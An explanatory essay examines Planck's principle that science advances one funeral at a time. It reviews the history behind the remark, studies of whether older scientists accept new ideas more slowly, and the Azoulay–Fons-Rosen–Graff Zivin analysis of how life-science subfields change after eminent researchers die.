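# Entrenched scientific paradigms, the senior researchers who sustain them, and what changes when they leave

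## What an entrenched paradigm is, and what Planck claimed

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with the ideas, rather than because the opponents are persuaded. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Historians, sociologists and economists use it to ask why some approaches dominate a field for decades, and whether eminent researchers sustain an approach after the evidence has turned against it. The question also applies to very young fields such as AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended, where a few people wrote the early research programmes.

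In *A Scientific Autobiography*, which appeared in English in 1950, Planck wrote that a new scientific truth does not triumph by making its opponents see the light, but because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows it. The German, which Today in Science History reproduces in *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, is less blunt and describes a tendency, with room for exceptions. There Planck wrote that a new truth does not *usually* win by conversion ("pflegt sich nicht") and that its opponents die out "gradually". He had hedged in the same way in a lecture to German engineers in Berlin on 17 February 1933 (date from Planck 1949, *Vorträge und Erinnerungen*). In the English text of that lecture, in *The Philosophy of Physics*, he said "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", a reference to the persecutor of Christians who became an apostle.

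Someone other than Planck coined the popular one-line version of his claim, that science advances one funeral at a time. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced "funeral by funeral" to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. A year later, Samuelson put it in his economics textbook, in a passage on how long Keynes's ideas took to become conventional wisdom.

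### The dispute behind the remark

The quarrel that prompted the remark was about heat. As a student, Planck taught himself thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, from the papers of Rudolf Clausius. There he found entropy, a quantity whose total increases in every natural process and so gives such processes a direction. Planck said that no means whatever can completely reverse the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one. By contrast, a weight that sinks as part of a pendulum's swing will, friction aside, climb back to its old height and leave nothing else altered.

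Few physicists then accepted the distinction. They thought heat passing to a lower temperature was the same sort of event as a weight sinking to a lower height, and a school called energetics, led by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm, made this analogy a basic law. If the analogy held, the second law of thermodynamics would no longer involve irreversibility. Absolute zero also became doubtful, because one can measure only differences in height, and the energeticists held that the same was true of temperature.

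Planck wrote that his sound arguments "fell on deaf ears" among his opponents in the dispute over energetics. In the lecture, he described Ostwald, Helm and the physicist Ernst Mach as "simply above argument". His doctoral thesis of 1879 had also made little impression. Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read it, Gustav Kirchhoff rejected its argument and Clausius did not answer his letters. But Einstein, in *Max Planck as Scientist*, praised the short polemic that Planck published against energetics in 1896 and thought it had undoubtedly had a significant influence on people working in the area.

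Planck's side won through an argument made by Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained heat through the motion of atoms. Boltzmann found a function of the state of a gas, H, that decreases with time. The negative of H behaves as entropy does, so the one-way flow of heat follows from the mechanics of very many atoms. Planck called his own contribution to the struggle "entirely superfluous".

All this supports Planck's remark less well than he supposed, first because he himself adopted an opponent's method. In the 1890s he was, as he admitted, somewhat hostile to the atomic theory. He held that entropy could never decrease, whereas Boltzmann thought a decrease was merely very improbable, and Planck approved the publication of a paper in which his student Ernst Zermelo attacked Boltzmann's proof. Then in 1900 Planck had a radiation formula that fitted the measurements but no theory to support it. Klein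 (1966), in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work*, recounts how Planck, having exhausted every other approach, put aside years of controversy and adopted Boltzmann's statistical method. He was 42 and an established professor. He then introduced energy quanta, a step he called "an act of desperation" thirty years later.

Ostwald changed his mind too. Guttmann (2009), in *Subjectivism and the Ergodic Approach*, quotes him conceding in 1909 that there was now "experimental proof" of the grainy nature of matter. Part of that proof came from Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles suspended in a liquid, which matched the predictions of atomic theory. According to *Brownian Motion*, an editorial essay in Einstein's collected papers, Mach remained sceptical until at least 1910, and scholars still argue over whether he ever accepted atoms. The same essay says that acceptance of atoms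 began to grow in the wider profession in 1850 or earlier, and it counts Ostwald and Helm among the fervent opponents who were left by 1900. Of the men Planck named, Mach fits his description best. Planck's remark is one party's recollection of a quarrel, written late in life, and is best treated as a hypothesis.

### Paradigm, normal science, entrenchment

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, popularised the hypothesis when he endorsed Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The same book gave the word "paradigm" its modern use. A paradigm is the set of shared questions, methods and assumptions within which a field does its ordinary work, which Kuhn called normal science. In *The Social Abduction of Science*, Duede and Evans (2021) summarise Kuhn as saying that scientists doing normal science extend accepted claims and do not try to refute them.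 Kuhn disagreed here with the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw the attempt to refute claims as the mark of science. Observations that violate the shared assumptions are anomalies, and in Kuhn's account the rising generation replaces the old assumptions with new ones.

Normal science can help researchers recognise anomalies by giving them firm expectations. Duede and Evans take the case of Wilhelm Röntgen, who in 1895 was running shielded cathode-ray tubes at unusually high voltages when he noticed a fluorescent screen glowing some feet away. Physicists had long known that magnets deflect cathode rays, but magnets did not deflect whatever was lighting the screen, and it passed through cardboard and aluminium. Only someone with firm expectations about cathode rays could have seen how strange this was. Röntgen also rightly refused to give up the rule about magnets without stringent reasons,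 because the rule was sound and the rays, which he called X-rays, were new.

So a paradigm that resists change may be working as it should. A paradigm is *entrenched* when people, posts and networks keep it more dominant than the evidence for it can explain. Long dominance alone cannot establish this, because correct theories also last. Physicists have accepted the conservation of energy since the nineteenth century, and nobody supposes that professors keep it in place by patronage. Planck said that in 1900 he would have given up any conviction except the two laws of thermodynamics. Both laws survived, so his refusal to give them up need not have been obstinacy.

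A mistaken approach may also last with nobody protecting it, because no decisive test is available. Where tests are quick, support from eminent scientists does little to prolong a mistaken approach. In 1899 Planck argued that Wien's law, a formula for how the energy of heat radiation is spread over wavelengths, held as widely as the second law of thermodynamics. New infrared measurements contradicted it, and in October 1900 he presented a replacement to the Berlin Physical Society. His colleague Heinrich Rubens checked the new formula against his own data that night and told him the next morning that it fitted. Few fields have measurements that can settle a question so quickly. In the others, a theory that has dominated for ten or thirty years may be true, may be false but hard to test, or may have supporters who control the posts.

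An entrenched theory may still be right, even if senior people keep its rivals from getting a fair hearing.

### Three claims in one remark

Planck's sentence combines three claims, about age, gatekeeping and recruitment. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The age claim is that older scientists change their minds less readily than younger ones. Testing it requires the dates when individual scientists accepted a new idea, their ages, and some measure of how much of the evidence had reached them. The choice of ideas matters as much as the dates. Suppose a senior chemist rejects ten new ideas in a career and nine of them fail. A historian who studies only the tenth will see an obstinate old man, while a fuller record would show someone with good judgement who made one serious mistake. Tests of the age claim should therefore include failed theories,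 although these leave thinner records.

Gatekeeping is control over who gets grants, posts, journal space or invitations, and the claim here is that eminent scientists keep others out while they are active. They need not be old or stubborn to do this. They may not even need to act deliberately, since a newcomer who expects a hostile referee may choose to work on something else. Gatekeeping both hurt and helped Planck's career. He entered a prize competition at Göttingen and received second prize, though the judges awarded no first. They had objected to his remarks on a law of Wilhelm Weber, the Göttingen professor of physics. Planck had sided with Weber's opponent, Helmholtz, and was sure that this cost him the first prize. The same remarks won him goodwill in Berlin. In 1889, after the death of Kirchhoff, who had criticized Planck's thesis, the Berlin faculty brought Planck in to replace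 him.

A single appointment proves nothing about a whole field. Better evidence would be a record of who enters a field, and with what ideas, before and after a leading figure leaves. Physics World's *Science flourishes when leading researchers die* reports that the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied this for 452 deaths in the life sciences. Duede and Evans argue that insiders are the best placed to notice an anomaly but the least likely to know the pattern from another field that would resolve it. If so, a field that shuts out outsiders, meaning researchers with little or no earlier work in it, loses some solutions as well as critics.

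The recruitment claim is that a field changes through the people it takes in. Even if scientists of every age converted at the same slow rate and no senior figure blocked anybody, a field could still turn over because its newcomers learned the new idea first. The claim can be tested by splitting the change in a field into conversions and replacements. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 10 of whom hold a new view. Over the next decade, 40 holders of the old view leave and 40 newcomers arrive, 35 of them with the new view. Among the 60 who stayed, 15 convert. The new view now has 60 adherents, and replacement accounts for 35 of the 50 it gained. If conversion had accounted for 35 and replacement for 15, Planck would have been wrong about the mechanism in that field, even though the new idea won on the same timetable.

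In the lecture, Planck goes directly from the remark about Saul and Paul to a plea for better school teaching, arguing that the future lies with the young. He thought it extremely dangerous for intermediate schools to take up relativity or quantum theory, and wanted them to give thorough elementary training instead. If he was right about how ideas spread, whoever designs the training has a good deal of influence over what the next generation finds obvious.

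### Comparing a field that loses its leader with one that does not

Entrenchment, as defined above, involves comparing a field as it is with how it would be if it had the same evidence but different people in charge. Nobody can observe the second case, but the death of a leader comes close to it, because the people change overnight while the evidence stays the same. Fields also change for other reasons, and researchers usually allow for this with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the cases an event affected and subtract the change in similar, unaffected cases over the same period.

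The table gives the average number of papers that outsiders publish per year in two invented fields of similar size. The leader of field A dies in 2010, while the leader of field B keeps working.

| Field | Before 2010 | After 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (leader dies) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| B (leader stays) | 18 | 24 | +6 |

Someone who looked only at field A would credit the death with 12 extra papers a year. Someone who compared the two fields only after 2010 would say 8. Both figures mislead, the 12 because outsiders were publishing more in both fields anyway, and the 8 because field A was already ahead. The difference-in-differences estimate is

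(32 − 20) − (24 − 18) = 6 papers a year.

The estimate assumes that without the death, field A would have gained the same 6 papers that field B gained. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, but researchers can check whether the two fields gained papers at a similar pace in the years before 2010. If A was already pulling away from B, the estimate is suspect. The estimate is also more reliable when the leader dies suddenly, because the timing is then much closer to random. A leader may instead retire because the subject has gone stale, and a long illness may slow a group for years before the death.

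The method also works only if the death doesn't affect field B, and it may. If 2 of the outsiders' papers in field A came from people who would otherwise have published in field B, then without the death B would have risen by 8, to 26. Field A would also have risen by 8, to 28, so the true effect on A is 4 papers. The method gives 6 because it counts field B's loss of 2 papers as part of field A's gain.

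Even a sound estimate of 6 does not identify the cause. The leader may have blocked outsiders, merely discouraged them, or answered the field's questions so well that they had little to add. Distinguishing these explanations requires more evidence, such as who sat on the grant panels and whether the newcomers' papers turned out to be good. With only two fields, the whole difference could also be luck, so researchers who use the method to study scientists' deaths pool hundreds of cases.

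## Whether older scientists accept new ideas more slowly

Planck's own dispute is a poor example of older scientists accepting new ideas more slowly. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) that Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and that Boltzmann, whose theory won physicists over to Planck's side, was fourteen years older. Messeri also noticed that, by Planck's account, little more than ten years passed between Planck's first attempts to win recognition and the general acceptance of his thesis, which is too short for one generation to replace another.

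### Darwin and the moving continents

Darwin himself expected younger scientists to be more open to his theory, writing in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he looked "with confidence to the future, to young and rising naturalists". David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this expectation in *Planck's Principle* (*Science*, 1978). They recorded whether each of 67 British scientists had accepted evolution within ten years of Darwin's book and, if so, how soon. According to Nintil's *age and science*, a review on a research blog, the 50 who had accepted it were on average 39.6 years old, and the 17 who had not were on average 48.1.

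Planck would have predicted that gap, but age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance, a correlation of about 0.3 at most. An 8.5-year gap can explain so little only if ages within each group varied by much more than that, so the two groups must have overlapped widely. Among the 50 converts, the older men were no slower to change their minds than the younger ones. Three-quarters of the sample changed their minds within a decade, so most of the shift came from persuasion, and any remaining effect of age concerns the minority who held out.

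Messeri found a stranger pattern in geologists' acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the mantle. Its forerunner, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, fell into disrepute after bitter attacks in the 1920s, and well into the 1960s most earth scientists believed that the crust does not move sideways. In 1966 and 1967, findings from the sea floor, the earth's magnetic field and earthquakes together supported the idea that it does. By the early 1970s the great majority of earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics.

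Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who worked on relevant problems in those years. He dated each scientist's acceptance to the year they took up research that assumed a mobile crust. Scientists who had adopted the new approach by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and the gap for 1964 adopters was twenty-three years. From 1966, as opinion shifted, the gap narrowed and then reversed. The early averages come from a small number of people, but a difference of two decades is hard to attribute to chance alone.

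Messeri explained the reversal by risk. While most colleagues regard a theory as heresy, adopting it can damage a career, and senior scientists can withstand that damage better than junior ones. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists, who have less invested in the old view, move faster. Messeri found the same pattern in McCann's study of the chemical revolution, in which Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory displaced phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors took the lead only after 1785, when conversion was well under way. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, points out that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within years once it accounted for the main phenomena. Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston all his life, was an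 exception.

An average over a whole episode would hide this kind of reversal, in which older scientists lead early and younger ones lead late. This may partly explain why other tests found so little effect of age. *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995), by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mark Walker, found that age had little or no effect on the acceptance of plate tectonics or of cliometrics (the use of economic theory and statistics in economic history), according to Nintil's summary. Diamond's own study of cliometrics found age to be only a weak factor. He also examined polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s and proved to be a mistake. Young scientists were no more likely than old ones to believe in it, which is evidence against the idea that the young are simply keener on anything new.

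Geoffrey Gorham's *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) is about James Jeans, the English physicist whose name is attached to the classical formula for heat radiation. Jeans at first opposed quantum theory but accepted it in his mid-thirties. One case cannot show how quickly a generation changes its mind, but this one is awkward for Planck, since the theory Jeans came to accept was Planck's own. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin cite Gorham, Hull and Levin when they write that the age claim has found "little empirical support whenever it has been put to the test".

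The largest comparison, which that verdict leaves out, is more favourable to Planck. The historian Frank Sulloway assembled 28 scientific controversies from 1543 to the 1960s, with almost 4,000 participants. Scientists below the sample's average age were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea as those above it, and supporters and opponents differed in average age by 14.6 years. The strength of the link varied greatly between disputes. For Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50 among 218 people, meaning younger people were much keener. For the nineteenth-century campaign against spontaneous generation, a conservative cause, it was +0.09 among 43 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. Enthusiasm for Freud is doubtful evidence of readiness to accept a scientific truth. A list of famous controversies also omits new ideas that nearly everyone accepted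 without a fight, which probably makes age look more important than it usually is.

### Everyday choices of topic and reference

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that scientific revolutions are a bad test of whether older scientists accept new ideas more slowly, because revolutions are rare and scientists who resist them after the evidence is in have a lot to lose. In normal science, no single finding compels researchers to change, so they can keep using a familiar method for decades without denying any evidence. If age matters, it should have a larger effect in normal science.

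In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) used the text of 20 million biomedical articles to compare how often researchers at different career stages built on new ideas. They identified new ideas by words and combinations of words that had recently entered titles and abstracts. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Nintil's summary gives rates of 22 per cent for researchers just starting out and 15 per cent for those forty years into their careers. The older group still tried new ideas, about two-thirds as often as the younger one.

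Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author tried newer ideas than any others, including teams made up only of young scientists. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. It seems that a senior scientist who hesitates to take up a new technique alone may still help a student use it. Packalen and Bhattacharya were more interested in adoption than invention. In a working-paper passage quoted by Diverse Education, a higher education magazine, they argue that a field advances when "a critical mass of people" try an idea out and find it fruitful.

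Acceptance also depends on whose idea it is. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, another analysis of biomedical research, traced how ideas spread through networks of researchers. Young innovators' ideas spread best close to the source, while mid-career innovators' ideas spread best further away. Young researchers were more open to adopting new ideas, but a young innovator's idea has to pass through more of the network to reach most of them.

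The largest study of this kind uses a simpler measure, the age of the works that scientists cite. In an early version, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans followed about 1.1 million researchers with careers of at least twenty years. The average cited work was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years. The version published in *Science* in May 2026, with Yiling Lin as an additional author, covers 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports the same rate of increase for this version, about one month for each year of career. Cui and colleagues call this increase the nostalgia effect.

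An increase of one month a year is small, since a scientist who stopped reading and kept citing the same works would see the average age of those works rise by twelve months a year. The differences between fields are also larger than the change over a career. Mathematicians cite works that are 12.7 years old on average and computer scientists works that are 7.1 years old, a gap of more than five years, while the gap between a newcomer and a scientist with forty years' experience is four years. In Evans's own figures, older scientists replace most of what they cite, a little more slowly than their juniors do, although he told Steimer that they are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

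The evidence that older scientists actively fight new ideas comes from a study that used software to sort 236 million citations by purpose. It counted a citation as critical if it contrasted or compared the citing work with the cited one. Scientists directed such citations disproportionately at people with shorter careers than their own, and the share of papers with at least one rose by about 15 per cent over thirty years of a career. But these citations don't necessarily show resistance to new ideas, since a chemist who reports that her method gives a higher yield than a rival's would be counted as critical. The share would also rise if experienced scientists had more earlier results of their own to compare with.

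According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper that a scientist cites most often over a career typically appeared two years before his or her own first publication. Wu, who learned network theory as a graduate student, admits that he now recommends twenty-year-old papers to his students. Scientists surely have some attachment to the papers they read early on, but the citation figure exaggerates it. In a forty-year career, a scientist has forty years to cite a paper from the start and only five to cite one from the thirty-fifth year, so even a scientist with no such attachment would tend to cite an early paper most.

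A better test compares the same group under different leadership. According to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*, Cui and colleagues examined more than 190,000 teams whose corresponding author, usually the person responsible for the paper, changed between publications. The teams cited considerably more recent work under a younger corresponding author. This design removes many of the differences between groups, though a team may pick a younger leader because it is starting on something new.

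Cui and colleagues also compared American references with British ones after 1994, when American universities could no longer make professors retire at 70. British universities could still enforce retirement at 65 until 2011, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. American references grew older relative to British ones. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the difference is statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. That difference is also too large to have come from retirement alone. If references age by one month for each year of an author's career, the average American author would have had to become between three and four career years older, relative to the British, within five years. Nintil cites an estimate that falling retirement accounts for only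 8 per cent of the rise in the average age of American scientists since 1993. Cui and colleagues could reply that older professors also change what their juniors cite, but the American comparison cannot separate that effect from any other difference between the two countries in the 1990s.

### Producing new ideas

Much of the publicity for the *Science* paper concerned a different finding, that older scientists produce fewer disruptive papers. A professor could lose the ability to produce new ideas and still accept other people's. Still, scientists who are closed to new ideas ought to produce fewer of their own, so the result has some bearing on Planck's claim.

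Researchers measure disruption by looking at how later papers cite a given paper. Let i be the number that cite the paper and none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The disruption index is then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

A high disruption score means that later authors build on the paper without going back to the work before it. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, the chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field. Novelty, which Cui and colleagues measure by unusual combinations of earlier work, rose with career age.

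Larrègue and Gingras think the index records only citation habits. If two later papers cite only the given paper and one cites it together with its references, the index is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, so three citations can make an obscure paper look disruptive. They also recalculated the country figures from the data released by Cui and colleagues. Iraq and Nigeria came top, with 57.5 and 56 per cent of papers scoring above zero. China, which the *Science* paper presented as an example of a young and disruptive country, was 66th with 26.9 per cent, even though researchers in all three countries had almost the same average academic age, between 5.2 and 5.5 years. The index is therefore measuring something other than scientific revolutions, perhaps the replacement of international references by local ones.

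The evidence for a decline with age does not rest on the disruption index alone. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) concluded that the index may mostly capture how widely other fields take up a result, and that earlier findings based on it need re-examination. But with at least ten years of citations, every alternative measure it tried also fell as scientists grew academically older. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors scored higher on disruption, whatever the team's size. Beginners may just cite differently, though, so this measure may not capture disruption either.

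Specialisation explains some of what looks like an effect of age. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years and ranked them by how widely they explored different fields. In every group, scientists' work became less disruptive as their careers went on. But the widest-ranging quarter were about as disruptive late in their careers as the narrowest quarter were at the start. The wide-ranging scientists also published substantially fewer papers a year, so hiring and grant committees that count papers will tend to pass them over.

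*资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes an October 2026 *PNAS* study by researchers including An Zeng of Beijing Normal University. They followed about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years and found, as earlier studies had, that highly disruptive papers became rarer with experience. But the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper that later work had not displaced rose from about 1 per cent early in a career to about 2.2 per cent after forty years.

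One explanation the researchers offer is that senior scientists attract more citations, press coverage and grants, which help to keep their papers in use. If so, the measure partly captures entrenchment, and a high score would reflect the author's position as much as the idea. Sam Arts of KU Leuven warned that a paper's survival in the citation network is not the same as the survival of its ideas. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University said that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper for tactical reasons, and the author list does not show whose idea it was.

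### Career stage and missing scientists

Hull and his co-authors measured age from birth, whereas Cui and colleagues measured it from first publication. The two usually rise together, along with rank, job security, administrative work and the number of students who depend on a laboratory's current line of research. Any of these could make a scientist more conservative, or freer to take risks, without any loss of mental flexibility. A head of department who cites old papers may just have less time to read. Cui and colleagues found that scientists who moved to another institution, changed topic or worked with younger people cited newer literature than those who did not. Such changes might keep people up to date, or people who keep up to date might be more likely to make them.

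Scientists with long careers are also a select group. The 64,385 whom Cui and colleagues followed for forty years make up about one in 200 of their full sample. Most of the others had shorter careers or had not yet been publishing for that long, so nobody knows whether they would have grown more conservative over a forty-year career.

The older case studies have a more awkward gap, because historians can date a conversion only if the scientist left some sign of it. Suppose a field has 60 older and 60 younger scientists, and 30 of the older and 45 of the younger accept a new theory while the rest reject it. The true acceptance rates are 50 and 75 per cent. Now suppose everybody publishes an opinion except 20 of the older sceptics, who see nothing to gain from a public quarrel. The historian finds opinions from only 40 older scientists, 30 of whom accepted the theory, and so calculates a rate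 of 75 per cent for both groups and finds no effect of age.

Silence can also distort the result the other way. If Messeri is right that young scientists avoid unorthodox ideas to protect their careers, some of them will have accepted such ideas in private. A junior geologist who believed in 1963 that continents move, but waited for a permanent post before publishing anything that assumed it, appears in Messeri's data as a late convert.

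## What happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies

Historians who try to date scientists' conversions to a new theory can only guess what those who never stated a view believed. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by counting papers. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research, and tracked how much other people published on those scientists' topics before and after the deaths. They then compared the results with topics whose leading figures were still alive. This design can show who moves into a subject after its leading figure dies, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

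### Stars, subfields and controls

The study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin began with 12,935 star scientists, roughly 5 per cent of the American academic workforce in the life sciences. Its online appendix, *Does Science One Funeral at a Time?* (the title leaves out the word "Advance"), lists eight ways to qualify as a star. The most common was funding, with 7,822 of the stars in the top 5 per cent for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Others qualified through citations, patents, membership of a national academy or prizes for promising researchers. Relying on funding tilts the pool towards costly work, since a laboratory that keeps monkeys needs much larger grants than one that studies worms.

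Of these stars, 452 died between 1975 and 2003. The publication records run to 2006, so they cover at least three years after each death. Azoulay and colleagues call the deaths premature only because the scientists were still publishing or winning grants. The average age at death was 61, but ages ranged from 34 to 91, and the list includes Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine and died at 80. Of the deaths, 229 followed a long illness and 185 were sudden, from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes.

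A scientist's field has no official boundary. Azoulay and colleagues drew one with the software behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the American government's free index of biomedical papers. The software compares the words in titles and abstracts, and the subject headings that professional indexers assign to each paper. The similarity of papers a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, a) = λ(j, a) × √(1/f(j)).

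The sum runs over every term j. Here f(j) is the term's frequency in the whole database, and λ(j, a) is larger the more often the term appears in paper a. Multiplying the two weights turns the square roots into 1/f(j). So a shared term that occurs 100 times in the database adds 10,000 times as much to the similarity of two papers as one that occurs a million times, other things being equal. The calculation doesn't use citations or co-authorship, which matters because Azoulay and colleagues wanted to study how both change after a death.

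One of the scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. They built a subfield around each of the 12 papers on which he was last author between 1998 and 2002. One is a 1998 *Science* paper on the genes that budding yeast uses when it forms spores. PubMed lists 152 papers related to it, and 72 remained after the researchers removed reviews, papers published after 2006 and papers in minor journals. One of the closest, a 2002 study of a protein that controls genes during cell division in yeast, has a similarity score of 94 per cent, and the most distant scores 62 per cent. Only 8 of the 72 have an author who had worked with Herskowitz, and 22 cite his paper.

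Repeating the procedure for all 452 stars gave 3,076 subfields, about seven for each star. The subfields were small, with an average of 76 papers by the year of the star's death. Half of all pairs of subfields for the same star had no paper in common.

Azoulay and colleagues then matched each subfield with a comparison whose leader had survived. For the yeast paper, they looked for other papers that *Science* published in 1998 whose last author was a living star of about Herskowitz's age and whose numbers of authors and citations were similar. Ten papers qualified. One was about the hepatitis C virus, and its last author, Alan Perelson of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. The papers that the software linked to Perelson's paper became a control subfield, which the researchers treated as if he had died in 2003.

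Matching produced 31,142 control subfields belonging to 5,809 living stars. Azoulay and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the dead stars' papers, which they could not match. They did not match subfields by size, but the control subfields held 77 papers on average at the date assigned as the star's death, almost the same as the 76 in the dead stars' subfields.

### From coefficient to percentage

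For the number of papers y that subfield i produces in year t, their equation is

E[y(i,t)] = exp[β₀ + β₁ AfterDeath(i,t) + β₂ (AfterDeath(i,t) × Treat(i)) + f(Age(i,t)) + δ(t) + γ(i)].

AfterDeath is 0 through the year of the death and 1 from the following year. For control subfields, it uses the year of the pretended death. Treat is 1 if the star really died and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures the change common to all subfields around that time, and β₂ measures the extra change where a star really died. The other terms account for the life cycle of a subfield, the general growth of science from year to year, and permanent differences between subfields, such as a need for expensive equipment.

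This model is difference-in-differences with multiplication in place of subtraction. The exponential makes each effect a percentage of what a subfield would otherwise have produced, which suits a sample where some subfields are many times larger than others. The model can also use the roughly 31 per cent of subfield-years that have no papers, which a model of the logarithm of the count could not.

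A coefficient β corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (e^β − 1). For papers by non-collaborators, β₂ is 0.082, which means a rise of about 8.5 per cent, so the conversion makes little difference. For collaborators, the coefficient is −0.232, which means a fall of 20.7 per cent rather than 23.2.

### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from everybody else

The table gives the main results, with standard errors in brackets. The counts exclude papers by the star, so they cannot fall just because the star stops publishing.

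| Written by | Papers: coefficient | Papers: change | NIH grants: coefficient | NIH grants: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −0.232 (0.057) | −20.7% | −0.265 (0.076) | −23.3% |
| Non-collaborators | 0.082 (0.029) | +8.6% | 0.110 (0.033) | +11.6% |
| All authors | 0.051 (0.029) | +5.2% | 0.046 (0.035) | +4.7% |

Taking two standard errors on either side of each estimate as a rough range for the true effect, papers by collaborators fall by 11 to 29 per cent and papers by non-collaborators rise by 3 to 15 per cent. For all authors together, the range runs from just below zero to a rise of about 11 per cent, so a star's death may leave the volume of work unchanged. An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), also found a lasting decline in the output of dead stars' co-authors.

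The total moves so little because the two groups differ in size. In the average subfield, collaborators write 11 per cent of the papers. If such a subfield produces ten papers a year, the collaborators' output falls by 20.7 per cent after the death, from 1.1 papers to 0.87, and the non-collaborators' output rises by 8.6 per cent, from 8.9 to 9.67. The total rises from 10 to 10.54, or about one extra paper every two years. On these figures, the collaborators' loss cancels about 30 per cent of the non-collaborators' gain. Azoulay and colleagues write later in the article that the loss "largely offset" the gain, which is stronger than their averages imply.

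Most real subfields are smaller than this. The average one receives about 3.3 papers a year from non-collaborators. When Azoulay and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the raw counts, a star's death added 0.41 papers a year to that figure, or about one paper every two and a half years. They could detect an effect this small only because they pooled thousands of subfields.

In the raw averages, activity peaks about two years before the death and then declines, both in subfields that lost a star and in the control subfields, whose stars were still alive. Part of this pattern comes from the software, which mostly links a paper to others published around the same time. The decline is gentler in the subfields that lost a star, and the 8.6 per cent measures that gap. There is no sign of a gap in the ten years before the death, but it widens steadily afterwards, as one would expect if researchers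 need several years to start projects on an unfamiliar subject.

### Who moves in, and what they bring

Almost all of the subfield's growth after the star's death came from people who had published little or nothing there. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors inside the subfield to take over. They tested this by calculating how much of each author's earlier work belonged to the subfield.

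This only partly matches Planck's idea, since many of these outsiders already had careers in other subjects. Only 1.24 per cent of the papers in the subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. But the study probably misses some young scientists, because Azoulay and colleagues could identify authors only if they were on the faculty of an American medical school or held NIH grants. Where a paper had several such authors, they used the one with the most earlier work in the subfield. A student who persuaded an established professor to try a new topic would not appear in the data.

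The extra papers were also unusually well cited. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper against all the biomedical papers of the same year, about 17 million in total, and estimated the effect of a death separately for each rank.

| Citation rank of the paper | Coefficient | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 (0.036) | −2.8% |
| Second quarter | 0.008 (0.033) | +0.8% |
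| Third quarter | 0.031 (0.032) | +3.1% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | 0.125 (0.035) | +13.3% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | 0.232 (0.049) | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | 0.320 (0.081) | +37.7% |

The effect increases with each higher citation bracket, and none of the three estimates below the top quarter is distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the top 1 per cent is the least precise, with a range of roughly 17 to 61 per cent. More than a third of the subfields never received a top 1 per cent paper from a non-collaborator, so they contribute nothing to that estimate. Citations also measure use more directly than quality. An outsider brings readers from another field, who could raise a paper's citation count even if it is no better than an insider's.

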